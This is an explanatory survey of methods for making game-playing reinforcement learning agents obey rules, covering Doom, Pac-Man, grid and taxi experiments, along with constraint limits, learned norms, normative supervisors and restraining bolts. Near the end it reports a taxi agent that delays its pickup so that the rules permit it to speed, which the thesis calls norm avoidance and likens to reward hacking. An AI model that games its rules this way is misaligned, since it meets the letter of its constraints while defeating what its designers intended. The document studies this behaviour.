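A rule closer to ethics appears in a set of six test tasks built on the shooting game Doom, which Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) present in *HASARD*. In the task "Collateral Damage", the agent stands still with a rocket launcher and earns a point for each enemy it kills. Neutral characters wander about near the enemies, and each one the agent kills adds 1 to its cost. Rockets take time to arrive and explode over a wide area, so the agent has to predict where everyone will be. A game lasts one minute. On the easiest level, the average results were:

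| Training method | Enemies killed | Neutral characters killed |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 78.61 | 41.06 |
| Fixed penalty of 1 per neutral death | 68.71 | 24.04 |
| Limit with a Lagrange multiplier | 29.09 | 5.61 |
| Limit with a PID-controlled multiplier | 43.27 | 5.03 |

The last method, a PID controller, comes from control engineering. It responds to the current excess over the limit, the accumulated excess and how fast the excess is changing, which reduces the multiplier's swings. Tomilin and colleagues found that it consistently met the limits across the six tasks and usually scored best, while the plain multiplier stayed close to the limits but fluctuated too much to always meet them. Later work such as *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) refines the controller, so far only in simulation.

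The experiment also supports Roy and colleagues' criticism of fixed penalties. In a separate series of runs, doubling the penalty from 1 to 2 cut neutral deaths from 24.60 to 8.55 and enemy deaths from 64.79 to 30.41. In another task, where the agent gathers health items and must avoid harmful ones, the same change reduced the score from 18.30 to zero.

The limit worked as intended, but the best agent still killed about five bystanders a minute. Tomilin and colleagues had chosen limits that were challenging but left some margin for error, which is reasonable for comparing algorithms but hard to defend as a rule about killing.

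Tomilin and colleagues also tried a limit of zero, under which a violation either ended the game at a heavy cost or caused a severe setback. In Collateral Damage, the agent with a plain multiplier killed 0.15 enemies, down from 29.09, and still didn't bring its cost down to zero. Scores were also close to zero in most of the other tasks, because mistakes had such severe consequences that the agents stopped exploring. The exception was a task that involves climbing down into a cave, in which the agent learned to reach the bottom without falling. The researchers suggest lowering the limit gradually to zero during training, but haven't tested this.

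### Acts that should never happen

Roy's thesis distinguishes rules that allow some tolerance, such as being on time, from absolute rules, such as not killing. Frequency limits suit the first kind. An agent that spends 1 percent of its time in lava has committed a minor violation. But an agent that makes ten moves a second makes 6,000 in ten minutes, so a 1 percent limit would permit 60 killings if each took one move. The agent could also kill more without exceeding the limit by prolonging the game with harmless moves, which lower the rate.

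A designer could count games instead of moves and allow a killing in at most one game out of a hundred. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a condition that guarantees such a limit. In a game of N moves, the chance of any violation is at most δ if the average violation rate stays below δ/N per move. For 1,000 moves and a 1 percent chance, the condition requires a rate below 0.001 percent of moves, which is a thousand times stricter than the lava rule in the Arena. A looser limit is sometimes enough, because violations may cluster in a few games.

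Clustering causes the same problem that Singh and colleagues found in Craftax, where agents with similar averages differed greatly in their worst episodes. In *Saute RL* (2022), a simulated robot car trained with a multiplier had an average cost of 16.65 per episode, but the cost was about 51 or more in a tenth of episodes.

The obvious alternative is a limit of zero. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that a positive limit suits things like wear or battery use but is the wrong goal when any violation is a catastrophe. They also explain why existing methods do badly when the limit is zero. Multipliers tend to produce agents that are either unsafe or too cautious. Another common method responds to a violation by reducing violations as fast as it can, ignoring the reward until the agent is back within the limit. A guard trained this way could learn to stay away from prisoners,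 the quickest way to stop striking them, and so never practise escorting them to the cells.

Wagner and colleagues require each update to make only part of the possible reduction in violations. Suppose the guard strikes a prisoner in 10 games out of 100, and the best possible update would reduce this to 6. With their "safety bias" set to one half, the update only has to reduce it to 8, which leaves more room to improve the guard's work. They prove that in a game with finitely many states and actions, an idealised version of this method ends with no violations, if that is possible, and with the highest return any policy without violations can have. The practical version has only a weaker, local guarantee. In tests on simulated robots, they report high safety and good performance. For a rule against killing, this method may well be a better starting point than a frequency limit, but it still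 needs to be tested in a game.

A learned policy with an average cost of zero in tests can also meet a situation the tests didn't cover. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that rules that must hold at every step are hard to learn, and that developers often enforce them with a separate mechanism such as a safety filter. The surrender check in the guard's behaviour tree is one such mechanism.

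### Violations during training and in tests

Much of the research on constraints aims to keep agents safe while they learn. Roy and colleagues say they have a different aim, and their method couldn't guarantee safety during learning. A multiplier rises only after the agent has broken a rule, and the success constraint encourages the agent to pass through forbidden behaviour on its way to something better. Even after an agent learns to comply, it may not keep complying. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, one group of simulated robots stayed within its limit for 700,000 steps, exceeded it until about step 900,000 and then came back under it.

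This hardly matters for a game character that trains in a studio, where falling into lava affects no players, but it would for one that kept learning against paying players, because its mistakes would affect them.

A studio still has to check whether the particular policy it saved obeys the rules. Roy and colleagues tested their agents for 10 episodes every 20,000 steps. Ten episodes are enough to estimate how much time an agent spends looking at a marker, but far too few to reliably detect a rare and serious act. If an agent kills a bystander in one game out of a hundred, a tester who runs ten games has less than a 10 percent chance of seeing it happen. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below one in a hundred, the tester would need about 300 games without a killing.

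## Learning a forbidden act from examples in Pac-Man

Penalties and limits both require a designer to write down the unwanted behaviour before training starts. An agent could instead infer what players were avoiding from recordings of acceptable play. Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues tried this in Pac-Man in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (2018). A shorter version, *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* (2019), reports the same results.

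### A harmless rule that costs points

Pac-Man moves through a maze eating dots while ghosts hunt him. He earns 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze. He loses 1 point with every step and 500 if he collides with a ghost, which also ends the game. The maze also contains two capsules. Eating one makes the ghosts "scared" for 40 frames. During that time they move at half speed, and he can eat them for 200 points each. An eaten ghost returns to the box in the centre and becomes dangerous again.

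The agent is not supposed to eat ghosts. In the team's maze, which has 97 dots, the maximum score is 2,170 points, or 1,370 if Pac-Man eats no ghosts. Following the rule can therefore lower a skilled player's score by 800 points, more than a third of the maximum, so an agent that maximizes only its score will often break the rule. Violations are also easy to count. The next two sections use the same test, and the second compares violation rates across methods.

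The rule has very little ethical content, so the game tests obedience rather than moral judgement. The ghosts come to no lasting harm, and Noothigattu and colleagues say they chose the rule for demonstration. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) also uses a "vegetarian" variant that protects only the blue ghost, a distinction with no obvious moral basis. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) recasts the ban as a duty of "benevolence", but its agent behaves exactly as it would under the plain ban.

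### Inferring a reward from recorded games

Noothigattu and colleagues generated their examples with a program for simplicity, though they would have preferred recordings of people. They trained this demonstrator on the ordinary score plus a penalty of 1,000 for each ghost eaten. To imitate human error, they made it move at random 3 percent of the time. They then recorded 100 of its games.

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from such recordings to a reward that would explain them. The team assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of four things:

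R_C = w₁ × (dots eaten) + w₂ × (game won) + w₃ × (ghosts eaten) + w₄ × (game lost)

For any set of weights, the algorithm can work out the best policy and estimate how often Pac-Man eats dots, eats ghosts, wins and loses under that policy. It then looks for weights that bring these figures closer to the demonstrator's. The version the team used produces several candidate sets of weights, and the designer chooses one after inspecting the resulting policies.

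The team first checked the method on recordings of an agent that simply played for points. The table gives the inferred weights in thousandths, since only their relative sizes matter:

| | Dot | Win | Ghost | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The game's own points | 10 | 500 | 200 | −500 |
| Inferred from play for points | 2.44 | 138.80 | 282.49 | −949.17 |
| Inferred from play that avoids eating ghosts | 2.84 | 55.07 | −970.59 | −234.34 |

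Noothigattu and colleagues consider the weights inferred in the check almost equivalent to the real ones for choosing the best way to play. However, a ghost is worth 20 dots in the real game and about 116 with the inferred weights. This made little difference in the team's maze, but in a maze with more dots and fewer ghosts, an agent with the inferred weights might abandon a hundred dots to chase one ghost.

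The algorithm used the second set of recordings to infer a large negative weight for eating ghosts. The team then trained a policy on this inferred reward. Over 100 games, the policy averaged 1,268.52 points out of a possible 1,370 and ate three ghosts in total.

This is a good result, but the researchers made the task much easier by listing "ghosts eaten" in advance as one of four features that could matter. The algorithm only had to find the sign and size of that feature's weight, not pick out the forbidden act from everything that happens in a game. The researchers leave learning constraints without hand-crafted features to future research.

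### Choosing between two policies

Noothigattu and colleagues point out that people may be good at showing what not to do but poor at scoring. They therefore trained a second policy by Q-learning on the game's points alone, rather than use the inferred policy for every move. The second policy averaged 1,675.86 points, with a best game of 2,144. A third program, the orchestrator, selects which of the two policies plays each move.

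The orchestrator is a contextual bandit. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and learns from the results. A contextual bandit also receives some information before each choice. Here the options are the two policies, and the information is the distance to the nearest scared ghost. The orchestrator estimates each policy's payoff at that distance and keeps track of how uncertain the estimate is. It draws a random value from the plausible range for each policy and picks the policy with the higher draw, so it still sometimes tries the one it knows less about. After the move it receives this payoff:

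payoff = λ [r_C + γV_C(s′)] + (1 − λ) [r_R + γV_R(s′)]

Here r_C is the inferred reward for the move, and r_R is the game's points for it. V_C and V_R are the values of the new state s′ under the two policies, which account for later consequences. The designer sets λ between 0 and 1, whereas the λ in the Ubisoft method adjusts itself. At 0 the orchestrator always uses the policy trained for points, and at 1 it always uses the one trained on the inferred reward.

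The team rescaled the inferred weights to roughly match the overall size of the game's points, making the penalty for eating a ghost about 930. If nothing else mattered, eating a ghost would have a payoff of 200(1 − λ) − 930λ, which turns negative when λ passes 0.18. In the experiment, the agent's behavior changed at a slightly higher λ. It ate many ghosts with λ at 0.215 or below and almost none above 0.22. The switch was as abrupt as in the villager example, so λ gave the designer little control between the two extremes.

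At moderate values above the threshold, the orchestrator used the policy trained for points until Pac-Man ate a capsule, then switched to the other policy until the ghosts recovered. This is sensible because Pac-Man can break the rule only while a ghost is scared. The team combined policies, rather than adding the two rewards together and training a single policy, so that a log could show which policy made each move. But the log doesn't show why a policy chose a particular move, and the researchers acknowledge that the policies may be hard to interpret.

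The experiment is a weak test of the orchestrator. The demonstrator had trained on the score, so the policy inferred from its games was already within about 100 points of the maximum. A better test would use demonstrators who follow the rule but play badly. The orchestrator also received the one fact that determines when the rule applies, which is whether a ghost is scared. A designer could produce the same switching with a behaviour tree that checks only that condition.

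### Learning from people with other goals

*A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Yueh-Hua Wu and Shou-De Lin, drops the requirement that demonstrators perform the agent's task. A shopping robot, for example, could learn from recordings of people wandering around a commercial district. Such recordings are cheaper to collect, and the people in them need no particular skill. The method assumes that most people behave ethically whatever they are trying to do.

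The program counts how often people took each action in each state and turns the counts into a "human policy". While the agent trains, the program adds an extra reward H to the ordinary one:

- H = −c_n × D, if the agent is more likely than people to take the action and people almost never take it (their probability is below a threshold τ_n)
- H = +c_p × D, if the agent is less likely than people to take the action and people usually take it (their probability is above a threshold τ_p)
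- H = 0 otherwise

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the agent's policy in that state differs from the human policy and is zero when the two are the same. The negative reward discourages acts that people avoid, and the positive reward encourages acts that people rarely neglect, such as helping someone who is hurt.

In one test, a robot had to fetch milk from across a 10-by-10 grid with 16 babies on the floor, five of them crying. The ordinary reward was 20 for reaching the milk and −1 for any other move, and it did not depend on the babies. The "people" were again simulated by a program, which walked at random but, with 95 percent probability, avoided quiet babies and comforted crying ones next to it. The trained robot crossed fewer quiet babies than a robot without ethics shaping, and it comforted more crying babies than the simulated people did because it had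 learned to plan a whole route. In two driving games, ethics shaping led agents to hit fewer injured cats and rescue more elderly people stranded in traffic, with little change in the number of collisions.

The milk test involves much less conflict than Pac-Man, because the robot can reach the milk in the minimum 18 steps by 48,620 different routes and can often avoid a baby without taking extra steps. In Pac-Man, suppose that recorded players eat a scared ghost in 1 percent of the cases where they could, while the agent does so in 60 percent. If eating and not eating are the only options, D is about 2.09. With c_n set to 100, the penalty is 209, just enough to outweigh the 200 points for the ghost. But once the agent has cut its rate to 10 percent, D falls to 0.14 and the penalty to 14, so the agent again gains more points than it loses by eating ghosts. The designer would need a much larger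 c_n and would have to find it by trial and error.

Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, make this criticism in general terms. A designer has to set the thresholds and penalty sizes by hand, which requires detailed knowledge of the task and the desired behaviour. Wu and Lin, for example, reported their best results across different values of c_n and c_p. Glazier and colleagues also expect the method to find many constraints that don't exist, because people may rarely do something even if they don't think it's wrong.

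### Separating the penalty from the score

Glazier and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the Pac-Man experiment, give their algorithm the ordinary reward, and it infers only the penalties that people seem to add. They call these penalties soft constraints. A hard constraint forbids something outright, whereas an agent can violate a soft one and take the penalty, as a driver might break the speed limit in an emergency. The penalty can apply to an action, a place or some feature of the situation.

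The method assumes that demonstrators are more likely to take a route the more it earns after penalties, with the probability growing exponentially. It then looks for the penalties that make the recorded routes most likely. At each step, it adjusts the penalty on a feature in proportion to this difference:

(how often the model expects the feature) − (how often it occurs in the recordings)

In Pac-Man, the model might predict three eaten ghosts per game from the score alone. If the recorded players eat almost none, the penalty for eating ghosts rises until the model's prediction matches the recordings. The model already predicts that players will eat the dots, so eating dots needs no penalty. The designer doesn't have to choose the size of any penalty, but the algorithm needs the ordinary reward and a model of how the game works.

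Glazier and colleagues tested the method on small grids, some with a 10 percent chance that a move would fail and send the agent in a random direction. With a suitable threshold for what counted as a mistake, the algorithm almost never inferred a constraint that wasn't there. In tests on 50 random grids, an agent that started with penalties learned on other grids earned more and learned faster than one that started without any. Glazier and colleagues say the Pac-Man system can't extract and transfer its constraints this way. They compared the new method only with an earlier one for hard constraints, so they didn't test their objections to orchestration and ethics shaping.

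### What recordings leave open

A player who never touches a capsule never eats a ghost. Recordings of such games could reflect a rule against eating ghosts, a rule against eating capsules or a habit of running away from every ghost. Glazier and colleagues note that many reward functions can lead to the same behaviour. Their method searches for a minimal set of constraints that explains the recordings. This is a reasonable way to choose an explanation, but it doesn't reveal the players' reasons. The designer's list of features can also rule out the correct explanation. The four-part reward in the Pac-Man experiment counts all ghosts together, so it could not express the vegetarian rule about the blue ghost.

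Recordings also contain little evidence about rare situations. Glazier and colleagues measured how often their algorithm inferred constraints that didn't exist, but not how often it missed real ones. They argue that the rate of missed constraints would be misleading, because if no sensible route passes near a forbidden square, no demonstration can show that it is forbidden. That is fair when comparing algorithms, but when the rule is an ethical one, the missed constraints may be the serious ones.

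The demonstrators may also be wrong. Occasional mistakes do limited damage, as the 3 percent of random moves in Pac-Man suggests, but collecting more recordings won't dilute a fault that most demonstrators share, as it would occasional mistakes. Ethics shaping is especially vulnerable to shared faults because it treats common behaviour as right. In the game with the injured cats, the simulated people put avoiding cats ahead of avoiding collisions with other cars, a ranking that many drivers would reject. Vishwanath and colleagues argue that expert demonstrators need to be aware of competing ethical perspectives. Noothigattu and colleagues expect real users to disagree about acceptable behaviour and suggest using their differences to improve what the agent learns.

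In all three experiments, a program generated the examples from rules or penalties that the researchers had written, and no recordings of people were used. The ethics in the Pac-Man experiment came from the 1,000-point penalty, although Vishwanath and colleagues list the system among those that take their ethics from a human expert or demonstrator. The results show that the algorithms can recover a rule known to be in the data. Finding an unwritten rule in human play could be much harder.

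### When an agent's behaviour counts as moral

In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) ask what would justify calling a trained agent's behaviour moral. They draw on metanormative theory, the branch of philosophy that studies what notions such as "right", "good" and "reason" have in common across morality, self-interest and other domains.

Knoks and Slavkovik observe that an action can be legal and in a person's interest but morally wrong, so calling an action moral means judging it by a specifically moral standard. In reinforcement learning, the ordinary reward can serve as a standard of self-interest, and the best policy by that standard is the one with the highest return. They argue that morality likewise needs its own reward function. A policy is then moral if it does best by the moral reward, and an action is moral if it belongs to such a policy.

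Knoks and Slavkovik apply this test to the Pac-Man system, and the system fails it. They are willing to call the policy trained for points rational, because it maximises the score. The inferred reward behind the other policy mixes points for dots and wins with a penalty for eating ghosts, so it represents neither self-interest nor morality. They conclude that there is no principled basis for calling the agent's behaviour moral.

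The inferred weights support Knoks and Slavkovik's argument. If the inferred reward were a moral standard, winning would be a moral achievement, and losing four games would be about as bad as eating one ghost. The researchers could have avoided mixing the score with the ghost penalty, since they trained their demonstrator with the two separate and the inference step merged them. The soft-constraint method keeps them apart, so it could supply the separate function that the argument requires. Knoks and Slavkovik prefer the approach of Rodriguez-Soto's team, which gives each value its own reward, but they object that its fixed ranking can't reflect how the importance of a moral consideration changes with the situation.

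The criticism matters less to a designer who only wants the agent not to eat ghosts. Anyone can count the ghosts an agent eats without looking at its reward, and 0.03 per game is low however the team obtained it. Knoks and Slavkovik accept that a set of norms gives a clear criterion once somebody has stipulated that the norms are moral, as the researchers did in vegan Pac-Man.

A separate ethical reward function can also reward terrible acts. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss "Cake or Death", a toy problem in which an agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill three of them. In one version of its world, killing earns an ethical reward of 3. They call the underlying moral theory very odd, but count the separate ethical function as a strength because it gives moral terms something to refer to. An agent that killed in that world would pass their test, but a Pac-Man agent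 whose reward mixed ethics with points would fail it even if it spared every ghost.

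## Checking each move against written norms in Pac-Man

The rule in vegan Pac-Man fits in one sentence, so it can be written down instead of learned from recordings. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues expressed it as a logical formula in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) and did not change the agent's reward. The agent learns to play for points. Before each move, a separate program, the normative supervisor, works out which available actions comply with the written norms, and the agent takes the compliant action with the highest Q-value. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues tested the supervisor with more sets of norms and ten times as many games in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (2022).

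### Norms as logical rules

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, prohibition and permission. The supervisor defines the other two in terms of obligation. A prohibition is an obligation not to do something. An act is weakly permitted if no norm forbids it, and strongly permitted if a norm explicitly allows it as an exception to a prohibition.

"Pac-Man must not eat ghosts" is a regulative norm, a rule about how to act. It can't guide the agent on its own, because the agent's only actions are North, South, East, West and Stop. The supervisor therefore also needs constitutive norms, which define when one thing counts as another. In this game, going north counts as eating a ghost if a scared ghost is within range to the north.

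Everyday rules have exceptions, which ordinary logic handles badly, because there a conclusion that follows from some facts still follows when more facts arrive. In defeasible logic, new information can overturn a conclusion. Neufeld and colleagues use a version called defeasible deontic logic, which has three types of rule:

- A strict rule has no exceptions.
- A defeasible rule holds unless something defeats it.
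- A defeater can block the conclusion of a defeasible rule but can't establish a conclusion itself. The team uses defeaters for strong permissions.

Suppose a guard must not strike prisoners (a defeasible rule) but may strike one who is attacking somebody (a defeater). The ban holds until a prisoner attacks someone. The defeater then blocks the ban, so the guard may strike that prisoner but doesn't have to. To make striking a duty, the designer would write a second defeasible rule and rank it above the ban.

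A theorem prover called SPINdle does the reasoning. To prove an obligation, it needs a supporting rule whose conditions hold. It then checks every rule for the opposite conclusion, and each must either have an unmet condition or be overridden by a stronger rule.

### One move, from state to choice

Suppose Pac-Man has just eaten a capsule and is in a vertical corridor at column 2, row 3. The blue ghost is two cells north, at column 2, row 5, and the orange ghost is on the far side of the maze. Pac-Man can go North, go South or Stop, and the agent's Q-values for these actions are 310, 240 and 225 (invented figures).

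The supervisor first turns the state into facts: where Pac-Man and the ghosts are, and that both ghosts are scared. It leaves out the dots, because no norm mentions them. Three rules matter here:

1. Pac-Man at (2, 3) and blue ghost at (2, 5) → blue ghost in range to the north
2. ⇒ obligatory not to eat the blue ghost
3. Blue ghost scared, blue ghost in range to the north, obligatory not to eat the blue ghost ⇒ obligatory not to go North

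The single arrow marks a strict rule and the double arrow a defeasible one. SPINdle first applies the range rule and concludes that the ghost is in range. The ban on eating the ghost has no conditions and no opposing rule, so it holds too. Every condition for the ban on North is now true, so SPINdle concludes that Pac-Man must not go North. It finds no ban on South or Stop. The supervisor passes those two actions to the agent, which would otherwise have gone North but now goes South, because South's 240 is more than Stop's 225.

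Moving north might have been harmless, since the ghosts move at random and the blue one could have turned away. Neufeld and colleagues cautiously count a ghost as in range if it could reach Pac-Man's next cell in one step. The supervisor writes new range rules for each state, which kept the list to about 50 rules at most on nearly every move. SPINdle took 1.1 milliseconds on average on a laptop, and 97 milliseconds at worst.

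The designer writes the ban once, and the prover derives which actions it rules out, whereas the surrender check in the guard's behaviour tree needs a copy for each kind of action.

### Choosing the lesser violation

Sometimes no action complies with the norms. In one state from the team's logs, a scared ghost was directly east of Pac-Man and another was just around a corner to the northwest. He could go east, go west or stop. Either move led towards a ghost, and if he stopped, the ghost to the east could walk into him.

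The supervisor then tests each action in turn. It adds the assumption that the action is obligatory, runs the prover again and computes a score from the prover's log:

score = (number of rules applied) − (number of rules defeated)

Assuming "East" defeats the rule against going East, and assuming "West" or "Stop" likewise defeats the rule against that action. When only the vegan norm is in force, East, West and Stop each break it once, so the agent uses its policy to choose among them.

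Neufeld and colleagues then added a second norm that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, he must do so while standing still. Philosophers call this a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it takes effect only when the agent breaks another obligation. The standard example is that Smith must not murder Jones, but if he does, he must do it gently. East and West would now each break two norms and Stop would break one, so the supervisor returned only Stop.

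The score is based on a principle that Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher, proposed for conflicts between commands in the Vedas. Under this principle, the norm that conflicts with the fewest others takes precedence. Counting violations is easy to check, but it ignores how serious each one is. An act that killed one person could score better than one that insulted two. The result also depends on how the designer words the norms, since splitting one norm into two makes a violation of it count twice.

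### Scores and ghosts eaten

The team trained two agents for 250 games each. The "safe" agent's training did not distinguish scared ghosts from dangerous ones, so it learned to avoid them all. The "hungry" agent could tell them apart and learned to hunt the scared ones. Each row below covers 1,000 test games:

| Agent | Norms in force | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
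|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | None | 90.5% | 1,208 | 0.007 | 0.06 |
| Safe | Vegan | 91.4% | 1,217 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| Hungry | None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Hungry | Vegan | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.023 | 0.02 |
| Hungry | Vegetarian (blue ghosts only) | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0 | 0.79 |

The supervisor cut the number of ghosts the hungry agent ate from about 1,740 to 43 without affecting how often it won. The designer can change the vegan rules to the vegetarian ones by deleting the norm about the orange ghost.

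Under the same vegan norm, the hungry agent ate 43 ghosts and the safe one ate 20. This is probably because the hungry agent still heads for scared ghosts until the supervisor stops it, so it more often ends up in positions with few options. A short test can miss these violations. In the 2021 experiments, a hungry agent under the vegan norm ate no ghosts in 100 games. At the later rate it would have eaten about four, so the difference is probably due to how the two hungry agents were trained as well as to luck.

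### How the remaining violations happened

The supervisor saves a report, with the positions of all the characters, whenever it finds no compliant action. In nearly all the reports on the vegan agents, Pac-Man was in a corridor or at a corner with a scared ghost on either side. In one of 2,000 games, a single ghost trapped him in a dead end. Neufeld and colleagues prove that no other situation in this maze forces a violation.

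A short trial of the vegetarian rules revealed a different problem. The norm was correct, but the game state changed after the supervisor checked a move. Pac-Man and the blue ghost moved onto a capsule at the same moment. The ghost was still dangerous at the time of the check, so no norm forbade the move. The game then made the ghost scared before deciding who had eaten whom, and Pac-Man ate it.

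The team then added a norm that, whenever a ghost was near, kept Pac-Man out of places where such accidents could happen. In 100 games with this norm, he ate no blue ghosts. But a better-trained agent ate none in 1,000 games even without the norm, partly because the dead end has no dots and the agent had no reason to enter it.

Two further sets of norms dealt with what happens after a violation. Under "all or nothing", once Pac-Man had eaten one ghost, he could eat any others. He broke the rule 55 times in 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts. Under "switch", a violation only allowed him to eat a ghost of the same colour again. He broke the rule 57 times and ate 68 ghosts. To apply these permissions, the supervisor stores each violation as a fact, such as "has eaten the blue ghost", for the rest of the game.

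Neufeld and colleagues consider these violation rates significantly higher than under the plain vegan norm. They suggest that the extra points from permitted ghosts led the agent into situations where it could not avoid eating a ghost. That is plausible if the agent was still learning with these permissions in place, but the difference between 55 or 57 violations and 43 is small enough to be due to chance.

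### An agent that doesn't know the rule

To prevent every violation, the team tried to keep Pac-Man away from the capsules by declaring their cells dangerous. Over 1,000 games, he ate no ghosts but won only 13.9 percent of the time, and his average score fell to 28. When the team closed off whole regions around the capsules, he lost every game because those regions also contained dots he needed.

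Pac-Man doesn't need the capsules to win, so the first result is a failure of the method. One cause was that each closed cell created a new dead end where ghosts could trap him, and he had to let them catch him if the only way out was across a capsule. The other cause was that the agent's Q-values didn't account for the ban. When the supervisor removed the best action, the second best was sometimes Stop, so Pac-Man stood still until the situation changed or a ghost ate him.

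The villager example shows why an agent might do this. Pushing through the corridor is worth 9 and the detour 6.56. If the agent can also wait, waiting is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, because the coin is still two moves away afterwards. When a supervisor removes "push through", waiting becomes the best option left on every move. The agent stands in front of the villager forever, because its Q-values are calculated as if it could push through on the next move. An agent that had trained with the ban would have learned that the corridor was worthless and taken the detour.

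*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a University of Luxembourg doctoral thesis, makes two related criticisms. The supervisor doesn't look far enough ahead to rule out legal moves that lead to positions where every later move is illegal. When no legal move is left, the agent also can't predict which illegal move will lead to more violations later, because it has only learned to predict points.

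In shielding, an older technique, a program combines safety rules with a simplified model of the game before play starts and computes a filter that keeps the agent out of unsafe states. The supervisor needs only the facts of the current state, not a model of the game, and a designer can change its norms during play. Neufeld and colleagues add that linear temporal logic, the usual language for shields, can't properly express contrary-to-duty obligations.

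For a studio, the supervisor keeps the main advantage of a script, since a designer can see which norm blocked a move and correct that norm without retraining the agent. It adds little computing time for one character, though choosing a lesser violation took 46 milliseconds on average, almost three frames in a game that runs at 60 frames a second. The supervisor works best when the agent can obey the norm with small changes to its behavior. If obeying means taking a different route through the whole level, the agent has to learn that route.

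### Using the supervisor during training

In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld lets the agent learn from the supervisor's checks, and the supervisor no longer blocks moves during training. After the agent chooses an action, SPINdle checks whether the norms forbid it. If they do, the agent receives a penalty in a reward separate from the points. The designer writes the norms and doesn't have to list every combination of state and action that deserves a penalty.

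Neufeld tried two ways of combining the rewards in a simplified Pac-Man. One was a weighted sum, as in the civility game. The other ranked the rewards, so that the agent avoided violations first and used points only to choose among the remaining options. Both led to the same policy, whatever the size of the penalty. A ranking should give this result, because no number of points can make up for even a small penalty, but a weighted sum does so only if the weight is large enough.

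Alcaraz builds on this method in a system called π-NoCCHIO, which handles norms whose exceptions are in dispute. Each interested party, such as a taxi company or the police, has a program that puts forward arguments about whether a norm applies. For example, the police forbid stopping on the road, the company replies that the vehicle is a taxi, and the police answer that there is a parking space nearby. An argument counts only if every argument against it is defeated, so here the ban applies. The agent receives −1 if it breaks a norm that still applies. It learns one set of Q-values for reward and another for violations, and it picks the action with the highest reward among those with the fewest expected violations.

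In the test, the agent drove a taxi on a 10-by-10 grid, with norms against speeding, driving on the pavement and stopping on the road. After two million training steps, it broke no norms and earned 77 of a possible 79 points. Alcaraz compared the agent only with a more tolerant version of itself, so the experiment doesn't show whether it does better than the move-by-move supervisor.

A second version of the game removed the time penalty while the taxi was empty, and the agent again broke no norms and earned the maximum reward. But it waited until evening to pick up its passenger, because a taxi carrying a passenger in the evening counted as late, and a late taxi was allowed to speed. Alcaraz calls this "norm avoidance" and compares it to reward hacking. The thesis then proposes ways to limit the problem.

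Training on the norms also gives up some of the supervisor's flexibility, because the agent can't follow a norm that wasn't part of its training. An operator can still switch π-NoCCHIO's existing norms on or off after training, provided the agent practised with such changes. In a third version of the game, the agent coped with a speeding ban that sometimes overrode the exception.

Neufeld (2023) concludes in a doctoral thesis, *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, that the two methods are "effective, albeit flawed, and best utilized in tandem". Training can steer the agent away from places where it would be trapped. The check can stop a forbidden move that training failed to eliminate, or apply a norm that the designer added later. Neither method would have made the taxi leave before evening, because every move it made while it waited was legal.

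## Training Pac-Man on norms that conflict or depend on time

The normative supervisor checks each move against the current state of the game, which is enough for a ban on eating ghosts. A norm with a deadline is harder to apply. For example, if Pac-Man must eat a ghost before he scores 100 points, the characters' positions when his score passes 100 don't show whether he has already eaten one. A program can apply this norm only if it keeps a record of what has happened since the game began.

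A normative restraining bolt gives each norm a small memory and deducts points when the agent breaks that norm. The name comes from the devices that force droids to obey in Star Wars. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) introduced the technique, which originally rewarded an agent for meeting safety requirements. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) adapted it to norms, which can have exceptions and deadlines and may apply only after someone has broken another norm.

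### From a norm to an automaton

The designer first describes how an agent would break the norm. The description is a formula in linear temporal logic, which adds words about time, such as "eventually" and "until", to the usual "and", "or" and "not". In the table, α is what the norm requires, β is the event that triggers it and δ is the deadline:

| Duty | Example | Formula for a violation |
|---|---|---|
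| Do α whenever β holds | Stand still after eating a ghost | eventually (β and not α) |
| Keep α true from β until δ | Guard the gate from nightfall until dawn | eventually (β and (not δ until not α)) |
| Bring about α after β and before δ | Eat a ghost before scoring 100 | eventually (β and (not α until δ)) |

A ban is a duty not to do something, so it fits the first row. The formula for the ghost deadline is:

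eventually (the score is 0 and (Pac-Man eats no ghost until the score reaches 100))

A standard procedure turns such a formula into a finite automaton, which is a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for every combination of facts. The ghost deadline needs three states:

| Present state | What happens | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| No duty | The game starts with a score of 0 | Ghost owed |
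| Ghost owed | Pac-Man eats a ghost | No duty |
| Ghost owed | The score reaches 100 | Norm broken |
| Ghost owed | Anything else | Ghost owed |

When the game starts, the automaton moves to "ghost owed". Eight moves later, Pac-Man has eaten six dots and has 52 points, and the automaton is still in "ghost owed". If he then eats a capsule and catches a ghost, the automaton returns to "no duty" and his score is no longer limited. If he keeps eating dots instead, the automaton enters "norm broken" when his score reaches 100, and the agent loses, say, 1,000 points of reward.

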